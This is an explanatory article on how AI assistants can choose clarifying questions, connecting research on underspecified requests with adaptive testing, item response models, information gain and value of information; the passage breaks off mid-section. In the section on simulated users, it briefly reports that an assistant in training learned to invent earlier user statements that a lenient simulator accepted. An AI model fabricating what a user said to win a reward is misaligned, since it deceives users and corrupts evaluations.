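# Adaptive questioning: how AI assistants can learn what a user wants in few questions

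## The problem: learning an unstated goal by asking

Adaptive questioning means choosing each question based on the answers so far, and stopping once those answers are good enough for the purpose. Examination bodies have long used it in adaptive testing, where a computer picks each question based on how the test-taker has done so far. AI assistants based on large language models face a similar problem whenever someone asks for something without saying everything that matters. The assistant can guess what is missing, or it can ask a clarifying question to find out what the user wants before it answers or acts. The hidden goal is what the user wants but has not fully said.

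### Why people leave things out

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, leaving several valid but conflicting responses possible. They describe a trip-planning program whose developer wrote instructions about tone and budget but not entry rules. The program may plan a week in China without mentioning visas, so the traveller may not learn about the visa requirements until reaching the border.

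*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses "underspecified" more narrowly, for a request that poses a clear problem but omits a fact needed to solve it. An ambiguous request, by contrast, has more than one reading. "Book a table at the Grand" is ambiguous in a town with two restaurants of that name, while "Book a table for Friday" is clear but omits the number of guests. Both kinds of request leave part of the user's goal unstated, but a missing fact, unlike ambiguity, doesn't show in the wording, so an assistant can fill in its own value without anyone noticing.

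Such requests are common, although nobody has a firm figure. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) analysed 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the share above 75%, based on 500 queries that people had sent to ChatGPT. A language model labelled those 500 queries, with instructions to count a query as underspecified if it lacked the detail needed for a concrete answer. That definition is broad and would include plenty of harmless requests.

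One reason for the omissions is the "principle of least effort", the tendency of people in conversation to say no more than they must (Laban and Hayashi, 2025, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*). Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* that people also leave out what seems obvious to them. Participants in their experiment had to describe a photograph so that an image generator could reproduce it. Although they could look at the photograph for as long as they liked, they left out details that they could provide when asked good questions.

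Others cannot state the goal because they do not yet know enough. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, assistants that run many searches and write a long report with citations. They collected two weeks of logs from three junior researchers and picked out the conversations in which the researcher rewrote the query after seeing an answer. In 176 of the 203 pairs of first and final queries, the final query added information. Of those 176 first queries, 45% lacked limits of scope, such as a period or a population, 37% lacked precise technical terms, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer. The sample contains only rewritten queries, so it cannot be used to estimate how often requests in general fall short. It is also unclear from the logs whether the researchers already had the missing details in mind or learned them from the first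 answer. This matters because a question can reveal a goal that already exists, but it may also help to form one.

### Two ways to go wrong

An assistant that never asks will sometimes act on a wrong guess, but guessing is not always a bad policy. Default behaviour covers what nearly everyone wants, though it tends to miss what depends on the particular case. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models met 41.1% of unstated requirements at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather where the weather matters.

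Those misses can make answers much worse. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) took 653 questions with images from Korean online forums and rewrote each one to state what the asker had left implicit. The rewriting alone raised the scores of the six models compared by 8 to 22 points. The smallest gained most, which suggests that stronger models infer more from context. But even GPT-5, then among the best, rose from 48.0% to 57.6%. Web search on the original questions helped less than the rewriting.

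A wrong guess is also hard to spot. When Wen and colleagues removed scope or terminology from research queries, the reports covered less of what the full query asked for, but the citations supported the claims about as well as before. The user therefore gets a well-sourced report on a related but different question. In most cases the agents showed no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead. Those reports lost more quality than the ones where the agent showed no sign of noticing, perhaps because the gaps were larger.

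The opposite error is to ask too much. The request "Book a flight to London", an example from Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Value of Information*, omits the budget, the departure time and the traveller's tolerance for layovers. An assistant that asks about every such point returns much of the work the user wanted to delegate. Each question imposes a burden, which is the time, effort and attention the user spends on it. Some questions yield nothing because the user does not know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, gives the example of asking an ordinary user about the internal state of a cache manager. Asking can even make the result worse. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, cite an earlier evaluation in which 29% of attempts to elicit preferences led to a response further from what the user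 wanted than a generic one.

Which of the two errors is worse depends on what happens after a mistake. If the user can easily correct it, a quick attempt may be better than asking a question. An assistant that drafts an email can guess more freely than one that buys a non-refundable ticket. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that weighs asking now against acting and being corrected later.

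### Three decisions

An assistant has to decide whether to ask at all, which question to ask, and when to stop. A single rule can in principle cover all three decisions. Dong and colleagues describe a loop in which the assistant compares asking its best question with acting at once. If the question is worth asking, the assistant asks it, takes in the answer and compares again. In practice, though, a system can make one of these decisions well and another badly.

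To ask about a gap in a request, an assistant must first notice it and then act on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models noticed ambiguity far more often than they asked about it. They tested ten models, all since superseded, on questions with more than one valid answer. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When told simply to answer the same questions, even the models most inclined to clarify did so only about 5% of the time. A high rate of asking doesn't show good judgment either, since an assistant that always asks will never miss a gap. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore scores agents on complete instructions as well as incomplete ones. Agents that asked at similar rates on the incomplete ones differed substantially in how often they made the right choice overall.

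An assistant can also learn to choose good questions without learning when to stop. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model to ask about details missing from a request for an image. When the number of questions was fixed to match the number of missing details, training raised the share of details recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the trained assistants could decide when to stop, they tended to stop too soon and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than with the fixed number. Their training had rewarded good questions within a fixed limit but had given them no practice in deciding when to stop.

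### Hidden goals, beliefs and a hotel in Lisbon

Suppose a user says "book me a hotel in Lisbon", and the assistant does not know whether the trip is for work or a holiday, or whether the user needs step-free access. Work and holiday are equally likely, and the best booking is the same for both. The probability that the user needs step-free access is 20%. A standard hotel is worth 10 to a user who does not need it and nothing to one who does. An accessible hotel is worth 7 to either user, perhaps because there are fewer to choose from or the location is worse.

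| | Standard hotel | Accessible hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Access not needed (80%) | 10 | 7 |
| Access needed (20%) | 0 | 7 |

The hidden goal here is a pair of facts, the purpose of the trip and the need for access. The assistant's belief is the probability it assigns to each possible goal. There are four possible goals. If the two facts are independent, work and holiday without the need for access have a probability of 40% each, and work and holiday with it have 10% each.

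Bayes' rule tells the assistant how to revise a belief after an answer. For each possible goal, multiply the old probability by the probability that a user with that goal would give this answer, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. In symbols, with θ for a goal:

new belief(θ) = old belief(θ) × P(answer | θ) ÷ total over all goals

Suppose the assistant asks whether the user needs an invoice made out to a company, and the user says yes. Suppose also that 80% of business travellers and 20% of holidaymakers would give that answer. Multiplying each goal's prior probability by its chance of a yes gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for work and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for a holiday. Dividing each by their total, 0.50, gives updated probabilities of 80% for work and 20% for a holiday. If both groups had been equally likely to say yes, the answer would not have changed the probabilities, because a question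 is informative only to the extent that users with different goals would answer it differently.

Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. It is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed, and its unit is the bit. A 50/50 belief has an entropy of 1 bit, an 80/20 belief about 0.72 bits, and certainty 0. The invoice answer therefore removed about 0.28 bits of uncertainty about the purpose of the trip. A single answer can also increase entropy. If a second, equally reliable answer pointed towards a holiday, the belief would return to 50/50 and the entropy to 1 bit. But averaged over all the answers a user might give, entropy never rises, provided the assistant's probabilities are right.

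Entropy does not account for how the assistant will use the answer. The invoice question reduced entropy but did not change the best booking. The value of information measures how much an answer would improve the final action on average, so it can rank questions differently.

In practice, an assistant isn't given a list of four goals, so it needs another source for the possible goals and their probabilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model describe possible intents in words and score how well each fits the conversation. Dong and colleagues prompt a model to state its probabilities, then to state them again after each imagined answer. Bose and colleagues train a small statistical model in advance on complete preference profiles. If people who want detailed explanations also tend to want worked examples, the model can use an answer about detail to update its estimate for examples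 without asking about them. The first two methods inherit the language model's errors about people. Methods that rely on profiles need data that few applications have, and they work poorly for users who differ from the people in that data.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory shows what an ideal assistant should do if its belief, its values and the burden it assigns to each question are correct. It also shows that when a question places no burden on the user, the answer can never lower the expected outcome for an assistant that makes the best use of it. The 29% of attempts that made matters worse don't contradict this result. They came from systems without that guarantee, and they show how far practice can fall short of the ideal.

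An easy first test uses recorded answers from real people. Researchers take a completed questionnaire, hide the answers, and let a procedure select which one to reveal next. They then check how well it predicts the rest. Because the answers came from real people, the test shows how few of them a good procedure needs. But each person answered in one fixed setting, so the record cannot show whether they would have answered differently if the questions had been worded or ordered another way, or whether they would have given up halfway.

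For free conversation, most researchers use a simulated user, a language model that is given a hidden goal and told to answer questions as a person with that goal would. Pranav M R and colleagues start with a very detailed description of a photograph, remove up to 15 details and turn the rest into a short request. The simulated user keeps the full description and answers only what the assistant asks. Because the researchers know exactly which details are missing, they can count how many the assistant recovers, even over thousands of conversations.

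Simulated users differ from people in ways that matter for clarifying questions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks, using the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, which tended to volunteer complete information and keep cooperating when the agent made mistakes. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), changing only the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate by as much as 9 points. Simulators can also reward bad behaviour. When Bose and colleagues used one that elaborated freely on its answers, an assistant in training learned to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulator accepted them. Results from simulated users are most useful for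 comparing methods under the same conditions, and are weak predictors of how people will fare.

Experiments with people can reveal effects that a simulator can't. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 participants everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, and had the assistant ask half of them two clarifying questions first. Those participants were more satisfied, spent less time checking the response, and accepted more responses unchanged, including some that broke a stated task requirement. Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute these effects to the questions and the personalised response together. Most such experiments are limited because the researchers supply part or all of the goal, as with the photograph that participants had to match. To detect steering, in which the questions themselves change what people say or want, researchers have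 to let people keep their own goals and compare the effects of different ways of asking.

Researchers can study deployed products, where users make real requests with real stakes, to see how often assistants ask questions, what they ask about and whether users reply or leave. But logs seldom contain the hidden goal, so researchers must infer it from later messages, as with the rewritten research queries. Users who are asked a question have also usually made a different kind of request from those who aren't, so a difference in satisfaction between the two groups may have little to do with the question.

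## What adaptive testing offers, and what does not carry over

Since the 1970s, adaptive tests have dealt with two of an assistant's three decisions: which question to ask next and when to stop. A test starts with an estimate of the person's trait level, the quantity it measures, such as mathematical ability or anxiety. This initial estimate is usually the population average. The computer picks a question, or item, from a stock called the item bank, scores the answer and updates the estimate. It then either stops or uses the new estimate to pick another item.

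Montgomery and Cutler (2013), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing for Public Opinion Surveys*, applied the method to political surveys. In their example, if a respondent has correctly explained a complicated Senate procedure, there is no point in asking how many branches the US government has. An ordinary branching questionnaire can also skip such questions, but its designers must write out every path, and with 11 yes/no items there are 1,024 paths to the last one. An adaptive test instead calculates which question to ask next after each answer, which requires a formula linking answers to the trait being measured.

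### The item response model

An item response model gives the probability of each answer for a person at a given trait level. The two-parameter version, for items with two possible answers, is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

P is the probability of a correct answer, or of a "yes". The person's trait level is t, on a scale where the population average is usually 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the trait level at which P is 50%, and its discrimination, a, determines how sharply P changes around that level. For example, if b is 0 and a is 1.5, P rises from 50% for an average person to 82% for someone one standard deviation above average. If a is 0.5, P rises only to 62%, so the answer is less useful for telling the two people apart.

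Fisher information measures how much an item sharpens the estimate at a given trait level. It compares how fast P changes as t changes with how noisy a single answer is. In this model P changes at the rate aP(1 − P), and a yes/no answer has a variance of P(1 − P). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives:

information = a² × P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25 when P is 50%. It falls to 0.09 when P is 90% and to about 0.01 when P is 99%. Among items with the same discrimination, the best one is therefore one that this person has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a predictable answer adds little information.

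If a test uses items that each person has a 50% chance of answering correctly, everyone gets about half of them wrong, which can be unpleasant. Some tests therefore use easier items, but they need more of them to reach the same precision. Linacre (2006), in *Computer Adaptive Tests (CAT), Item Selection, Standard Errors and Stopping Rules*, calculated that aiming for 70% correct answers takes about 20% more items, aiming for 80% takes about 60% more, and aiming for 90% makes the test almost three times as long.

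### How many items a precise score takes

If answers are independent once the trait level is fixed, their information adds up. The standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate, is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A common textbook rule is to stop the test when the standard error falls below 0.30, which requires a total of 1/0.30², or about 11.1. A starting belief in the form of a standard normal distribution has a variance of 1 and supplies 1 unit of that total, so the items must supply the other 10.1.

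A perfectly targeted item with a = 1.5 supplies 2.25 × 0.25, or 0.5625, so the test needs at least 18 of them. With a = 2, each item supplies 1 unit and 11 are enough. The same calculation gives the minimum for other levels of precision:

| Standard error to reach | Items at a = 1 | Items at a = 1.5 | Items at a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 21 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 41 | 18 | 11 |
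| 0.2 | 96 | 43 | 24 |

Halving the standard error takes four times the information, so the number of questions rises quickly as the precision target gets stricter. *Development of a Computerized Adaptive Test for Problematic Mobile Phone Use* shows this pattern in a replay of real answers from 885 people who had completed a full item bank. The adaptive version needed an average of 4.07 items to reach a standard error of 0.5, 6.93 to reach 0.4 and 14.27 to reach 0.3. Its scores correlated with those from the full bank at 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97, so about ten extra items raised the correlation by only 0.04. These correlations somewhat overstate how well the short versions match the full bank, because the same answers count towards both scores.

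The minimum in the table assumes that every item suits the person, but at the start of a test there isn't yet enough information to choose such items. If the estimate is 0 while the true trait level is 2, an item with a = 2 and b = 0 appears four times as informative as one with a = 1 and the same difficulty. At the true level it supplies only 0.07 units, against 0.11 for the less discriminating item, because someone at 2 is almost certain to answer it correctly. *Item Response Theory*, a review of the field by Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), describes this early weakness and one remedy, saving the most discriminating items for later. Montgomery and Cutler used another. Their procedure calculates how uncertain the estimate would be after each possible answer to each remaining item, then picks the item with the lowest average uncertainty.

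Both methods look only one question ahead. Planning the whole sequence would be better in principle, but Chen and colleagues note that finding the exact best sequence is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently as the problem grows. Montgomery and Cutler report that the usual criteria for choosing questions give similar results after about 30 items but differ when there is room for only a few, as there would be in a conversation with an assistant.

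### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of items, which makes the burden predictable but leaves some scores less precise than others. Stopping at a set standard error makes the scores similarly precise, but some people then face a very long test. For *EuleApp©*, a test of early literacy with a bank of 177 items, a standard-error rule needed a median of 21 items but a mean of 36.5. Nine in ten tests finished within 54 items, while the rest would have used the whole bank. The developers therefore relaxed the required precision after 49 items and added a rule to end tests whose standard errors had stopped changing.

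A related rule stops the test when no remaining item offers enough information. It helps with people the item bank doesn't suit, often those with little to report. Anxiety questionnaires, for example, consist mostly of items about symptoms. Nearly every answer from someone without symptoms is predictable, so the standard error stays high and, without this rule, the test would continue.

*Reducing patient burden of PROMs in healthcare through advanced computerized adaptive testing* (Luijten, Schalet and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in about 3,300 adaptive tests of anxiety and about 3,300 of depressive symptoms, taken mostly by Dutch children and teenagers. The tests asked between 4 and 12 questions, stopping early if the standard error fell to 0.32. Respondents with no symptoms always got all 12. The researchers replayed the tests with an extra rule that stopped when the latest answer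 had barely lowered the standard error. The average length fell from 9.98 to 5.58 questions for anxiety and from 8.13 to 4.79 for depressive symptoms.

Most scores barely changed, but those of symptom-free respondents shifted by 3.2 and 4.3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10, where a difference of about 3 points can matter clinically. Amagai et al. (2025) were more cautious about such savings. In a set of health questionnaires, they found that a stopping rule based on changes in the standard error notably increased the share of unreliable scores, as did fixed lengths of eight items or fewer. Lowering the maximum length gave the best balance.

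An assistant that keeps asking until it is confident could make the same mistake with an easy-going user. Someone who has no view on hotel décor will give vague or inconsistent answers, and more questions about décor won't help. A rule to stop when new answers add little information would end the questioning, but the assistant still wouldn't know whether the user has no preference or the questions are bad.

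Other tests need only sort people into classes, such as pass and fail. The sequential probability ratio test does this by comparing two hypotheses, one placing the person just above the cutoff and the other just below. After each answer, it divides the probability of all the answers so far under the first hypothesis by their probability under the second. If the test designer accepts a 5% risk of each kind of error, the test stops when the ratio rises above 19 or falls below 1/19.

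Suppose the two hypotheses lie half a unit on either side of the cutoff, and every item has a = 1.5 and a difficulty exactly at the cutoff. Each "yes" multiplies the ratio by about 2.1 and each "no" divides it by the same amount, so the test ends when one kind of answer leads by four. A person two units above the cutoff needs between four and five items on average. Someone exactly on the cutoff needs 16 on average and is equally likely to end up in either class.

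The ratio test needs far fewer questions than a test that demands near-certainty about everyone, because it accepts either classification for people very close to the pass mark. Linacre considered a test that stops once there is 95% confidence about which side of the mark a person is on. With items of discrimination a = 1, someone one unit from the mark needs at least 16 items, and someone a tenth of a unit away needs 1,537.

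Sorting also changes which question is best. For the ratio test, it makes sense to choose the items most informative at the cutoff, even if the person seems far from it. With more than two classes, the test can choose items for the nearest cutoff, one of the methods Suen (2022) compared in simulations. The exact measure of information seems to matter less. *Effects of Item-Selection Criteria on Classification Testing* found in simulations that three such measures gave very similar test lengths and accuracy. An assistant's task is often more like sorting than scoring, because it must eventually choose one action from several.

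### Limits on the choice of items

When choosing the next item, large testing programmes usually consider its topic as well as how informative it is. This practice, called content balancing, gives each test a planned mix of topics. An arithmetic test might need set shares of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The computer finds the topic furthest below its share and picks an informative item from it.

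An assistant could use a similar rule to make sure it covers essential topics. Without one, it might spend all its questions on a traveller's taste in hotels and never ask about a medical need that rules most of them out. A short list of topics to settle before any purchase would guard against that, though some users would have to answer questions that don't apply to them.

Exposure control limits how often the same item appears. If a few items come up in nearly every test, people can share them and later candidates can prepare the answers. A common method chooses at random among the few most informative items, which makes the test somewhat longer.

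Leaks of this kind matter little for an assistant, because its users have no reason to cheat. Varying the questions would still keep one badly worded question from reaching every user. It would also produce answers to questions that the assistant currently ranks low, and developers need those answers to find out whether the ranking is wrong.

Differential item functioning occurs when an item works differently for people who have the same trait level but belong to different groups. Chen and colleagues' example is a reading test with a passage on a subject that one group knows better. In the model, membership in that group adds a constant, γ, to a(t − b). With a = 1.5 and γ = 1, a person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly without the group advantage and a 73% chance with it. On this item, the advantage is indistinguishable from an extra 0.67 units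 of ability (γ divided by a).

Suppose an assistant asks users whether they are experts on a subject. If two groups know equally much but one is more willing to claim expertise, the assistant will make its answers too advanced for that group. Testers look for items with this problem by comparing people from different groups whose other answers suggest the same trait level. The comparison works only if enough of those other items function the same way for everyone. Chen and colleagues explain that if every item shifts in proportion to its discrimination, the answers look exactly as they would if the groups really differed in the trait. If an assistant words each question afresh, its developers may also never collect enough answers to any one wording to make the comparison.

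### What the savings amount to

How many questions an adaptive test saves depends on what it is compared with. It is easy to improve on asking every question in a full item bank, because many of them are redundant for any one person. Comparison with a well-chosen short, fixed questionnaire is a harder test of whether adapting helps.

Montgomery and Cutler made that harder comparison. They gave 64 multiple-choice questions about politics to 810 people recruited online and used the answers to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination. They then recruited 820 new people, of whom 401 began with ten fixed questions, chosen to discriminate well and cover a range of difficulty, and 419 with ten chosen adaptively. Both groups then answered the other 54 questions, so the researchers could compare each person's ten-question score with a score based on all 64.

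Six adaptive questions came closer to the full 64-question score than ten fixed ones did, which is the source of the often-quoted 40% saving. That saving is an extrapolation, because everyone in the experiment answered all the questions. The study therefore shows that fewer answers can provide the same information, but not whether a shorter questionnaire would make people more likely to finish or answer more carefully. Both effects are plausible, since *So many questions, so little time* (Montgomery and Rossiter, 2020) notes that long surveys can lead to less informative answers.

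Adaptive testing's advantage was greatest for people far from the average. A fixed questionnaire uses items suited to the middle, where most people are, and does nearly as well there. In one of Montgomery and Cutler's simulations, five fixed items gave an estimate of −0.53 for a respondent whose true level was −1. The last two items added almost nothing because they were far too hard. Five adaptive items gave −0.89. Among the real respondents, the five-item fixed version put 21% in the most extreme categories, compared with 5% for the adaptive version. For an assistant, this suggests that a standard set of questions may serve typical users well, and that adapting matters more for unusual ones.

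Part of any saving may come from asking fewer questions rather than from adapting them. To separate the two effects, *Leveraging computerized adaptive testing for cost-effective evaluation of large language models* compared adaptive with random selection from a bank of 2,815 medical questions, using simulated test-takers. With 50 questions each, adaptive selection gave significantly smaller errors, so adapting did help. Random selection is a weak baseline, though, because designers of fixed tests would not choose questions at random.

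A study of energy use is closer to what an assistant does. In *Dynamic Question Ordering in Online Surveys*, Early, Mankoff and Fienberg (2016) wanted to predict how much energy a prospective tenant would use in a given home. Their method took what it could from the rental advertisement, then asked the tenant for the rest. At each step it picked the question expected to narrow the prediction's range the most, after a penalty for the effort of answering. Counting the windows, for example, had a higher penalty than saying how many people will live there.

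The method produced useful predictions with under 30% of the effort of asking every question. But over the first ten questions, its accuracy improved no faster than with a fixed order, although the predictions became more certain. Much of the reduction in effort probably came from leaving questions out, which a good fixed questionnaire could also do.

### Which assumptions hold for an assistant

These savings depend on assumptions about the questions and the people who answer them. The assumption that most obviously fails for an assistant is that somebody has calibrated the item bank. Montgomery and Cutler needed 810 people to estimate the parameters of 64 questions. They also warn that the people in the calibration sample should resemble those who will take the test. An assistant usually makes up questions to fit the request, so it has no measured values of a and b to put into the formula.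 Most of the methods described earlier replace them with a language model's estimates of how users with different goals would answer. A standard error calculated from such estimates could look precise and still be badly wrong. Calibration remains possible for a product that handles the same kind of request many times. A travel company, for example, could write a fixed set of questions and calibrate them on its customers' answers.

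Standard adaptive tests also measure only one trait or a few. Some of what users want behaves like a trait. A preference for brief answers or a reluctance to spend money affects many choices, so one answer helps predict others. But many parts of a goal are separate facts. Questions about related matters won't reveal the date someone wants to fly, so the assistant has to ask for it. Montgomery and Cutler likewise recommend adaptive testing for surveys only when researchers want a respondent's position on an underlying scale and have no interest in the particular answers.

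Diagnostic classification models are the closest match in testing for facts with a few possible values. They describe a person by a list of yes/no attributes, such as which skills a student has mastered, and allow for careless mistakes and lucky guesses. The need for step-free access in the hotel example is one such attribute. Suppose 95% of users who need it say so when asked, and 2% of the others say yes by mistake. If the initial probability that a user needs it is 20%, a "yes" raises that to about 92% and a "no" lowers it to about 1%. One question is enough here, while a test of a continuous trait might need 18.

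The example also shows why the toss-up rule must be applied carefully. In the item response model, the ideal item would be a toss-up even if the examiner already knew the person's exact trait level. A good clarifying question is usually one that the user can answer without hesitation but the assistant cannot predict. Expected information gain, the average amount by which an answer would reduce uncertainty, covers both situations, so many methods for assistants use it instead of Fisher information.

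Long lists of facts are difficult because the possible combinations multiply. The photographs in the experiments by Pranav M R and colleagues had up to 15 missing details. Fifteen details would have 32,768 combinations even if each had only two possible values. Models with several continuous traits also become much harder to compute as traits are added, and their stopping rules become less reliable. *Working mechanism of a multidimensional computerized adaptive test for fatigue* describes a patient whose standard error met the required level and then rose again after more questions.

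An assistant can avoid this problem by predicting the missing answers directly instead of estimating traits. Chen and colleagues point out that item response models closely resemble the methods that recommend films by comparing a user's ratings with other people's. Those methods predict missing ratings without needing to measure anything about the user. Early and colleagues similarly estimated a tenant's missing answers from the most similar homes in their data. Direct prediction suits an assistant better than a trait score, provided the assistant has data on similar people.

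Item response models also assume that answers are independent given the trait. This assumption is less likely to hold in conversation, because people remember what they have just said. A user who has called price the top priority may keep choosing the cheapest option partly to be consistent, and the assistant would then count one piece of evidence several times. Suppose the 18 items in the earlier calculation were really nine pairs, and the second answer in each pair only repeated the first. The formula would give a standard error of 0.30, but the true error would be about 0.41.

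Montgomery and Cutler advise against adaptive testing where the order of questions strongly affects the answers. An assistant can instead account for these effects by estimating how likely each answer is, given both the user's goal and the conversation so far. Language models can take the whole conversation into account, but they may not discount a repeated answer by the right amount.

A test also assumes that the trait stays stable during measurement. Mathematical ability changes little in an hour, but a user may learn during the conversation what is available or what a choice involves. Some of the researchers who rewrote their queries after reading a first answer may have been learning in this way. If the goal changes, early answers describe something the user no longer wants, but the standard error still shrinks with each added answer.

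If an assistant's model allows preferences to change, its uncertainty about them grows again over time. Suppose the estimate of a preference has a standard error of 0.30, and the preference could have shifted between two sessions with a variance of 0.05. The standard error then rises to about 0.37, and it may be worth asking again. Allowing for change keeps the assistant from being overconfident, but doesn't show whether its own questions caused the change.

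The remaining assumption is that the respondent gains from an accurate result. This holds more often for an assistant's users than for exam candidates, who want a high score whether or not they deserve it, or for survey respondents, who seldom gain anything from accuracy. Someone who wants a suitable hotel has good reason to answer truthfully. That reason weakens if the assistant works for the seller, because a user who reveals the most they would pay may be charged that amount.

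Even when a user answers truthfully, a more precise estimate helps them only up to a point. A standard-error rule continues the questions until the estimate is precise enough, regardless of whether the added precision is useful or how much of the user's time it takes. An assistant instead needs to weigh the value of the information against the burden of answering. In the hotel example, an answer about access changes the booking only if it raises the probability of needing step-free access above 30%.

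## How to put a value on a question

An assistant can rank its questions by expected information gain or by value of information. In the hotel example, the two rankings start with different questions.

### Expected information gain

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed judging an experiment by how much it should teach the experimenter. The measure comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which also supplied entropy. If the experiment is a question and its result is the user's answer, the expected information gain is the average drop in entropy:

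gain = H(goal) − average of H(goal | answer)

H is entropy in bits, and the vertical bar means "given". The average is over the possible answers, each weighted by how likely the assistant thinks it is.

The assistant's belief about the hotel has an entropy of 1.72 bits: 1 bit about the purpose of the trip and 0.72 bits about step-free access. A truthful answer about whether the trip is for work or holiday leaves 0.72 bits, so the information gain is 1 bit. A truthful answer about access leaves 1 bit, so the gain is 0.72 bits. By this measure, the assistant should ask about the purpose first.

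The same quantity has another form, which is often easier to calculate. The total uncertainty about goal and answer together is the same whichever of the two comes first in the sum:

H(goal) + average of H(answer | goal) = H(answer) + average of H(goal | answer)

Moving one term to each side gives:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | goal)

H(answer) measures how hard the answer is to predict now. The term after the minus sign measures how hard the answer would be to predict if the assistant knew the user's goal. This remaining uncertainty is noise from slips, misreadings and questions on which the user has no settled view.

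Suppose users answer the work-or-holiday question wrongly 10% of the time, perhaps because many trips are a bit of both. The two answers are still equally likely, so the entropy is still 1 bit, but 0.47 bits of that are now noise. The gain falls to 0.53 bits, less than the 0.72 bits from a truthful answer about access, so the access question is now the better one to ask. It remains slightly better even with the error rates assumed for it earlier (5% of users who need access say they don't, and 2% of the others say they do), which reduce its gain to 0.56 bits.

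Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, illustrate the role of noise with a game of 20 Questions, in which a language model has to guess a famous person. It already knows that the person is a man born in the 20th century. The figures are made up for illustration:

| Next question | Entropy of the answer | Noise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
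| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The model can't predict the answer about metal, and knowing who the man was wouldn't help it much. A method that ignores noise would rank this question second, ahead of the one about artists. Choudhury and colleagues point out that several earlier methods ignored noise, and that this saves no computing because both terms come from the same model outputs.

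Without noise, the gain is the entropy of the answer. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) assumes that answers are truthful and that all solutions that fit the request are equally likely. Under those assumptions, the best yes/no question splits the remaining solutions in half. Questions with more answer options can gain more, up to 2 bits for four options and 3 bits for eight. The assistant could even list every possible solution and ask the user to pick one. In the hotel example, a menu of the four goals would gain all 1.72 bits. Kobalczyk and colleagues object that such a menu makes the user examine every option, and prefer questions with few answers that divide the solutions evenly.

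### Information about later predictions

Some details of a user's goal don't affect what the assistant will do next. One variant of information gain therefore measures how much an answer reveals about later predictions instead of about the goal itself. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) treats these as two separate measures of a sample's value. The predictive measure is older than its current name, and *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces it to work by David MacKay in 1992.

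Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, call it expected predictive information gain. In the terms used here:

predictive gain = average of [H(later choice) − average of H(later choice | answer)]

The outer average covers the later choices the assistant expects to predict, weighted by how often each will come up. Suppose each later choice depends entirely on one of the two facts about the trip. If the assistant only has to predict whether a standard hotel will suit the user, the access question scores 0.72 bits and the purpose question scores 0 bits. If it will plan the whole trip, and nine out of ten later choices depend on the purpose, the purpose question scores 0.9 bits and the access question scores 0.07 bits.

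The two kinds of gain can differ without limit. Bickford Smith and colleagues describe a model that learns an unknown curve from measurements, when only the stretch between 0 and 1 matters. With enough measurements taken far enough from that stretch, the information gained about the whole curve grows towards infinity while the information gained about the stretch approaches zero. An assistant could likewise learn a lot about someone's taste in interiors without getting any closer to a suitable booking.

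The predictive gain is zero exactly when no possible answer would change the prediction, as *When, Where, How* (2026) notes for a recent version of this measure. But an answer can change the prediction without changing the best action. Suppose the assistant asks whether the user would like a hotel with a lift. Everyone who needs step-free access says yes, and so do 60% of the others. A "no" rules out the need for access, while a "yes" raises its probability from 20% to 29%. The question has a predictive gain of 0.13 bits about whether a standard hotel will suit the user. Yet the standard hotel remains the better booking after either answer, because the probability that the user needs step-free access stays below 30%.

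### Value of information

Lindley was concerned with experiments meant to produce knowledge rather than a decision. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000), Raiffa and Schlaifer wanted to make the theory of utility and subjective probability usable for the economics of sampling, where someone pays for data to make a decision. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is the other standard reference for the idea that the value of information is how much it improves the decision.

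The calculation starts with the value of acting now. For each action, multiply its worth under each goal by the probability of that goal and add up the results. The value of acting now is the highest of these totals:

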